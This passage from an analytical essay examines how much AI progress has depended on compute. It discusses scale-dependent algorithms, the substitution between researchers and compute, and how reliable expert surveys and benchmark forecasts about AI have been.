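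Scale alone can even produce measured algorithmic progress, without any new invention. If a developer trains the same modern design every year with a growing budget, then on the paper's extrapolation the design's efficiency advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. The share calculation would count the same work as rapid algorithmic progress in the first comparison and as none in the second.

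*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts algorithmic advances by whether they depend on compute, and finds that the most important ones tend to. In its tests on a small model, the compute-dependent advances either had no effect or slightly reduced performance, so a researcher who tested only small models could have discarded the most important ones. Other advances helped at every scale.

The opposite mistake is possible too. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. A laboratory short of compute would have trouble telling which innovations work at large scale.

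The case for scale has weak points. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used at most about 10^18 operations, but its conclusions extend to around 10^23, so they depend on the trends holding over an untested 100,000-fold range. Ho also notes that AI systems improved a good deal in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain.

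His preferred explanation for much of the progress is better data. Developers used to train on raw text from the web, and now they filter it, choose the mixture carefully and add large amounts of text written by other models. If better data caused most of the gains, "algorithmic progress" is partly the wrong name for them, and they may depend less on the size of the training run. They would still require compute, though, because developers need chips to generate and test synthetic data.

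If algorithmic gains depend strongly on scale, a slowdown in compute would slow progress both directly and by reducing those gains. The 59% in the table would then understate the share of past progress that depended on compute. If better data explains most of the gains, the 59% may be more accurate.

### Hardware or labour?

Carl Shulman, who developed the hardware overhang idea with Sandberg, compares compute with human labour instead of with algorithms. He argues that the compute available for AI has grown by many factors of ten, while the labour applied to AI and its software has grown by only a few. Under plausible ways of dividing the credit, hardware growth therefore explains more of past progress than labour growth does. He also attributes some software gains to hardware, because programmers were adapting their methods to larger machines. He concludes that a forecast should use compute,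 labour and time, but give compute the most attention because it has changed the most.

Critics object that a constant number of researchers still produces new algorithms every year, so slow growth in labour doesn't mean slow growth in algorithms. Old methods also stop improving at some point. For example, nobody expects a 1960s chatbot to match GPT-3, however fast the computer.

Whether hardware or software contributed more to progress in computer chess depends on the standard of play used as the target. With a modern program, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about one-fiftieth of the winner's computation. With modern hardware, it could have won for well under a thousandth of the money. Hardware therefore contributed more to reaching the 1995 standard. Software looks far more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because more computing power can hardly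 raise the old program to that level.

Shulman's argument covers all compute, including what companies bought with larger budgets, so it isn't specific evidence for the role of falling prices. The gap between the growth of compute and the growth of labour has also narrowed at the leading companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that their staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025, not far behind the 3.3-fold annual growth in the total stock of AI chips. This makes it harder to argue that compute changed a lot in recent years while labour hardly changed.

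### Can researchers and compute replace each other?

Economists try to measure how strongly companies shift between researchers and computing when their relative prices change. This elasticity of substitution helps estimate how much a laboratory would lose if it had plenty of researchers but few chips, which growth rates can't show. If wages rise by 1% compared with the price of computing and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. The two inputs replace each other fairly easily when the elasticity is above 1, while a shortage of either holds back the other when it is below 1. The values of ρ in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, from −1.2 to −0.15, correspond to elasticities of about 0.45 to 0.87.

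Those values came from other parts of the economy. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations.

The first model's inputs are researchers and raw compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, so if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company would use about six times as much compute per researcher. This suggests that good researchers can make up for a lack of chips, perhaps by designing better experiments or choosing them more carefully.

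Their second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments that a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute, and the cost per experiment has risen faster than wages. In this model the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that a company needs researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, so hiring more researchers without running more experiments would add nothing.

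So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether research needs compute in general or experiments near the frontier. The data are also rough, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. They acknowledge that if this ratio changed much over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. OpenAI's ratio for 2024 is also in doubt, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites another estimate for that year, in which only 10% of the company's research and development compute went into final training runs.

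Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who thought the programme might go five times faster with ten times the compute. That is more than the formula from the discussion of the Auburn survey allows. If compute and labour have equal weight and can't easily replace each other, ten times the compute can speed up research by at most √10, or about 3.2 times. So the researcher must think that compute matters more than labour at Gemini, or that it can replace labour quite well. This is one person's offhand guess, but it comes from the kind of laboratory that CSET's survey hardly reached.

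The two inputs are also becoming harder to separate, because AI systems now do some of the research and they run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company short of researchers can increasingly buy compute to do something like their work. Even if people or ideas are the scarce input, as CSET's respondents thought, more hardware could therefore speed up progress, provided the AI systems are good at the scarce parts of the work.

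Economists have not yet worked all of this into one model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers when AI labour can substitute for human labour, and leaves a full account of compute's roles in research to later work. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill think experiments are the best way to get better evidence. For example, a laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and staff and compare what they achieve, though this would be expensive.

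*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another survey as a much cheaper option. Research managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, twice the compute and the same researchers, and twice as much of both. If they expected little extra progress from either change alone but twice as much from both together, that would be evidence that researchers and compute can't replace each other. The Auburn team's question about unlimited compute covered only part of this.

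## How accurate expert forecasts of AI have been

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the surveys to judge what more hardware would do. Respondents' answers change a lot with the wording of the question, only about one in seven of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, and AI experts have often been wrong on questions with known answers. In addition, no future event can show whether the answers about hardware were right.

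### How much the wording changes the answer

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI, meaning machines that can do every task, by 2047, but a 50% chance of machines that can do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation immediately or very soon afterwards. Grace and colleagues find the gap surprising and don't know what caused it. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't an accident of one sample.

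They point to differences in how the questions were set up. Only the tasks question included the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the occupations question, people had to say when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for it. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs.

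In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the contrast "makes no sense", and suggested treating 2047 as what researchers think and using 2116 only for comparison with answers to the same question in other years. Thezvi also suggested a possible defence of the respondents, that they expected people to keep machines out of at least one job. But AI Impacts had told them to consider feasibility, not adoption, so anyone who answered that way ignored the instructions. The preference for 2047 seems reasonable, but it is based on which question seems clearer, not on evidence that the answers to it are more accurate.

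Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. Half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would reach given probabilities, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing, and their 50% point was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for given years, the fixed-years framing, and their 50% point was 34 years away. A respondent with no firm opinion might say that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within about 15 years. If AI Impacts instead asks for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years, the same person might say 10%, 30% and 60%, which puts the 50% point at about 33 years.

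The published date of 2047 combines the two halves, which would have given 2040 and 2057 separately. Even the later date was only 34 years away, compared with the 37 years that both halves together had given in 2022, so researchers probably did bring their dates forward between the two surveys.

AI Impacts found these effects by asking about dates in several ways, but it has asked about hardware in only one way, as a percentage of progress lost. Nobody knows how respondents would have answered a differently worded question with the same meaning, so the 2022 median of 60% could be quite robust or as sensitive to wording as the 2116 forecast.

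AI Impacts could easily test whether the wording affects the answers by asking half of the respondents how much progress would have remained and others how much would have been lost. The two medians should add up to about 100%. If both were 60%, respondents would be reacting to the wording. The test would also show whether many respondents confuse the two quantities. A third group could estimate how many years later AI would have reached its present level, which is closer to what people want to know when they ask about dates.

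Small differences between medians can also mislead, because people like round numbers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked one random group how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It asked another group how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control AI. The second event is narrower, so it can't be more likely, but its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. thezvi attributes most of this difference to rounding. Hardly anyone answers 7%, so the median moves from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents say 10% or more. That share was 47% for the broad question and 51% for the narrow one. Rounding may also explain much of the rise in the hardware median from 50% to 60% between 2016 and 2022.

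Examples inside a question can have an even bigger effect. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of some rare events. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts this result would hold widely, since she knows of only one case. It is still a reason to worry that the sample answer of 75 in the 2016 hardware question influenced responses.

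### The people who did not answer

Critics object that a survey with a 15% response rate can't represent the field, because people with strong opinions about the future of AI may be more likely to answer. Some medical journals expect a response rate of at least 60%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2025 account of the method, Grace replies that 15% is typical or high for a survey of this kind. One review of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but its results suggest a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A recent survey of AI researchers with similar recruitment had a 4% response rate. This is a good defence of the team's effort, but a survey with a typical response rate can still have a biased sample.

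Her arguments about how bias could enter the survey are stronger. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have based their decision to take part on particular questions. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even if everyone who dropped out had held the same extreme view, the medians would hardly have changed.

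That last argument doesn't apply to the 85% who never took part. If they all disagreed with the respondents, the true median could be almost anything. The team used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. The share of women among respondents was 66% of the share among non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average researcher. Respondents' citation counts made no significant difference to the dates they gave for HLMI.

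Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others and were only 84% as likely to reply as the average. They made up about 39% of the respondents in the regional comparison, but would have made up about 46% without this response bias. Correcting for it would make the average forecast date less than a year earlier.

The most worrying gap for the hardware question is the shortage of industry researchers among respondents. Suppose that 30% of non-respondents and 18% of respondents work in industry, roughly the ratio the team found. Suppose also that people in industry would say, on average, that slower price falls would have reduced AI progress by 70%, and everyone else would say 50%. The survey average would then be 53.6%, compared with 55.6% for everyone invited. These figures are invented, but they suggest that even a large difference of opinion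 between industry and academia would distort the result by only a few points.

It is harder to rule out that people's opinions affected whether they responded, because nobody can look up what a non-respondent thinks. In 2024, AI Impacts invited people who declined its survey to explain why through a link. Grace counts reasons from only 12 of them, two of whom mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One worry was that long-term risks would draw attention away from present problems. People with that worry may well give unusual answers about extinction, but there is little reason to think their views on chip prices are unusual.

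In her own list of the survey's most serious weaknesses, Grace puts the experts' predictions first, calling them "inconsistent and unreliable". She puts non-response bias third, and that order seems right for the hardware question.

### Forecasts that people can now check

Enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts in Donald Michie's 1972 poll. If its figures are counts of people, about 60% of respondents expected human-level AI within 50 years. They were too early, because it hadn't arrived by 2022. The rest could still be right. The 2016 AI Impacts survey put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2025 at 10%. HLMI didn't arrive, but this isn't evidence of a mistake, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

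AI Impacts also asks about smaller milestones, some of which should come much sooner. Two examples are writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade and pass a plagiarism detector, and answering easily googled questions better than an expert with internet access. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists both among the tasks that experts expected to take years, as an example of how they kept underestimating AI between 2022 and 2024. ChatGPT appeared less than four months after the 2022 survey closed, and students were soon handing in essays it had written. The essay forecast therefore looks too slow, although people can argue about what grades those essays deserved.

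AI Impacts' definition of these milestones makes forecasts that were too late easier to spot than forecasts that were too early. It counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories *could* do it within a year if it chose to. An early demonstration shows that a forecast was too late, but if the date passes without one, the forecast may still have been right, because perhaps no laboratory tried. One task, for example, is to enter a two-legged robot in a five-kilometre street race against the fastest human runners, which no company has much reason to do. A record of such milestones will therefore tend to make experts look too cautious, even if they are too optimistic just as often.

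Respondents to the newer surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, although they gave an earlier date for HLMI. Either the 2016 respondents expected most of the tasks too soon, or the later ones expected them too late.

Mathematics will provide a clearer test. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the 2023 respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems that top journals would publish and 27 years to solve a famous open problem. The full definitions require AI to prove the theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to solve the problem without further human input. If AI meets either definition before 2030, the respondents' forecast for that task will have been at least 15 years too late.

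Forecasts about benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, are much easier to check because they predict a score for a given date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that in 2021 experts greatly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023 organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt.

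The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants in its 2022 tournament also greatly underestimated how well language models would score on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. These errors are not fully independent, because anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was bound to be wrong on all three tests.

It isn't clear that knowing about AI made forecasts more accurate. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did, but Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions, many of which had nothing to do with AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts were further off than forecasters in the earlier benchmark forecasts.

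FRI's newer panel, LEAP, has already been surprised in a similar way. In November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, although a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

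A reader's comment under FRI's article makes this error look smaller. The set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. A score of 14% corresponds to about two problems, so the experts' forecast for 2026 was off by three problems. The error was still large, because AI reached in weeks a level they had expected to take five years.

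### How forecasters did on 2025

Forecasts in a survey about 2025 were more accurate. The AI Digest, an online publication, recruited 421 people through its newsletter and social media, and Epoch AI later compared their forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Level when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
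| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

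The median forecast was almost exactly right for two of the five benchmarks, too high for one and too low for two. Some forecasters had help because they answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. On Cybench, many forecasters thought that companies would hesitate to publish high scores because they might suggest that a model was dangerous.

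The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used an old number for OpenAI. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

These people were not typical AI experts. Almost three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the 421 expected HLMI by 2030. People who expect fast progress tend to look accurate in a year of fast progress, so their success is weak evidence that they would forecast accurately in a slow one.

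Their beliefs about when HLMI would arrive also made little difference to their accuracy. Those who expected it by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others and were slightly less accurate overall, by a margin that could easily be chance. A good one-year record therefore isn't much help in deciding whose date for HLMI to believe.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

Since 2021, forecasts of what AI systems can do have more often been too low than too high. The same is true of forecasts of revenue in 2025 and, in the 2022 tournament, of the cost of training runs. But forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and public concern about AI, and most of Michie's respondents expected human-level AI far too soon.

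The benchmark record gives some support for moving the 2047 date earlier, since respondents who underestimate next year's systems may also underestimate those of 2040. But the step from test scores to human-level AI is disputed, and someone could forecast every score correctly and still be wrong about AGI by decades. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who at one point expected AGI by around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how strongly they treat high scores as evidence of progress towards human-level AI.

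Experts may have forecast benchmark scores that were too low because they underestimated how much compute developers would use, or because they underestimated what a given amount of compute would achieve. The low forecasts therefore don't show that experts underestimate what hardware can do. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run was far too low, so underestimating compute use probably explains at least part of their error on the benchmarks. To separate the two causes, FRI would have to ask forecasters what score a model will reach with a fixed amount of compute.

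### Why nobody can score the hardware answers

Organisers usually score forecasts by comparing the stated probabilities with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. If an event happens, someone who gave it an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. Scores over many questions show whose probabilities deserve trust.

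The rule needs an outcome, and the AI Impacts hardware question will never have one because it concerns a hypothetical past decade. If one researcher says AI would have made 20% less progress and another says 80%, no later event will show which was closer. Even the arrival of HLMI wouldn't help, since both could have expected it in the same year.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends asking conditional questions, such as how a forecast would change under different levels of investment, but the answers can be only partly tested. Suppose a forecaster says that the best model of 2028 will score 70% on some test if chips become twice as cheap by then, and 60% if they don't. Chips do become twice as cheap, and the best model scores 71%. The first forecast was excellent, but the ten-point difference, which is the forecaster's opinion about the effect of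 hardware, remains untested because nobody can observe how the best model would have scored if chips hadn't become twice as cheap.

The difference might not reflect a forecaster's opinion about hardware. Chips could become cheap because AI companies had run out of money and stopped buying them. A forecaster who thought this likely might predict a lower score with cheap chips and still believe that cheap chips help. A careful organiser would specify why the price fell, for example because a new factory opened.

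### What can stand in for a score

Sometimes an event outside developers' control changes how much hardware they can get, which creates a natural experiment. For example, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Researchers could compare how far the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones before the restrictions and a few years after they began. If the gap grew from 12 months to 18, to take invented numbers, a first estimate would be that the loss of chips had set Chinese developers back six months.

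That estimate could be wrong in either direction. If Chinese companies stockpiled chips beforehand or rented computers abroad, they lost less hardware than the rules suggest. They can also learn from American research and train on the outputs of American models. If every developer in the world had lost the same share of its chips, there would have been no better-equipped rivals to copy, and the delay could have been much longer. Export controls are therefore better evidence of how a shortage affects followers than of how it would affect the whole field, which is what AI Impacts asked about.

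A worldwide chip shortage affects the leaders too, leaving no unaffected group to compare them with. Shortages also tend to come when demand is high, which for AI chips is when AI is going well, so a naive comparison might make expensive chips appear to speed up progress. The flat stretch in Epoch AI's price data, from 2023 to mid-2024, is a mild case of this problem. Developers kept increasing their training budgets, so the period is little evidence of what flat prices would do to a field with flat budgets.

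Natural experiments are more useful if someone collects forecasts beforehand. FRI could ask its panel now how many months the best Chinese model will be behind the best American one at the end of 2028, and how far behind it would be if the restrictions ended next year. One of the two forecasts could then be scored against the actual gap. If panelists who think hardware is very important kept predicting gaps that were too wide, that would count against their view.

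Checking answers for consistency is easier and can start with existing data. In 2023, about 200 of the roughly 2,750 people who answered questions about milestones gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a higher chance of reaching a milestone within 10 years than within 20. That is impossible, so the team removed those answers. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made a similar mistake. The hardware question can't be checked this way, because each person gives a single number and any number from 0 to 100 is valid.

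A researcher could remove everyone who gave impossible answers about milestones from the published responses and see whether the hardware results change. If many of the suspicious answers of 0% and 100% disappeared, that would support the team's view that some people had misunderstood the question. Future surveys could also check for consistency by asking a second hardware question with a different price fall. Someone who thinks AI would have made 50% less progress with a 5-fold fall in price, for example, shouldn't say that it would have made only 40% less with a 2-fold fall. These checks can't show that the remaining answers are accurate, because a person could answer consistently and still be wrong about hardware.

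A third approach is to score people on questions that do resolve and then look at what the most accurate ones believe about hardware. FRI says it wants to find the panelists who were most accurate on questions like the programming test and see what they think about other topics. Something similar may be possible with the AI Impacts data as the milestones come due, because each person asked about tasks gave forecasts for four of them. But only some of these people also answered the hardware question, so the groups would be small.

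This approach assumes that people who are accurate on one subject will be accurate on another. The 2025 survey gives reason to doubt that, since people with very different dates for HLMI did about equally well. Questions closer to hardware would be a better test. An organiser could ask forecasters to predict the best score in 2027 by any model, and the best score by a model trained with no more than 10^25 operations. The difference between the two scores would measure a benefit of extra compute, although the organiser would often have to estimate how much compute a company had used. It would still leave out any help the extra compute had given researchers in finding new methods, which is the effect Legg and McCarthy would have disagreed about most.
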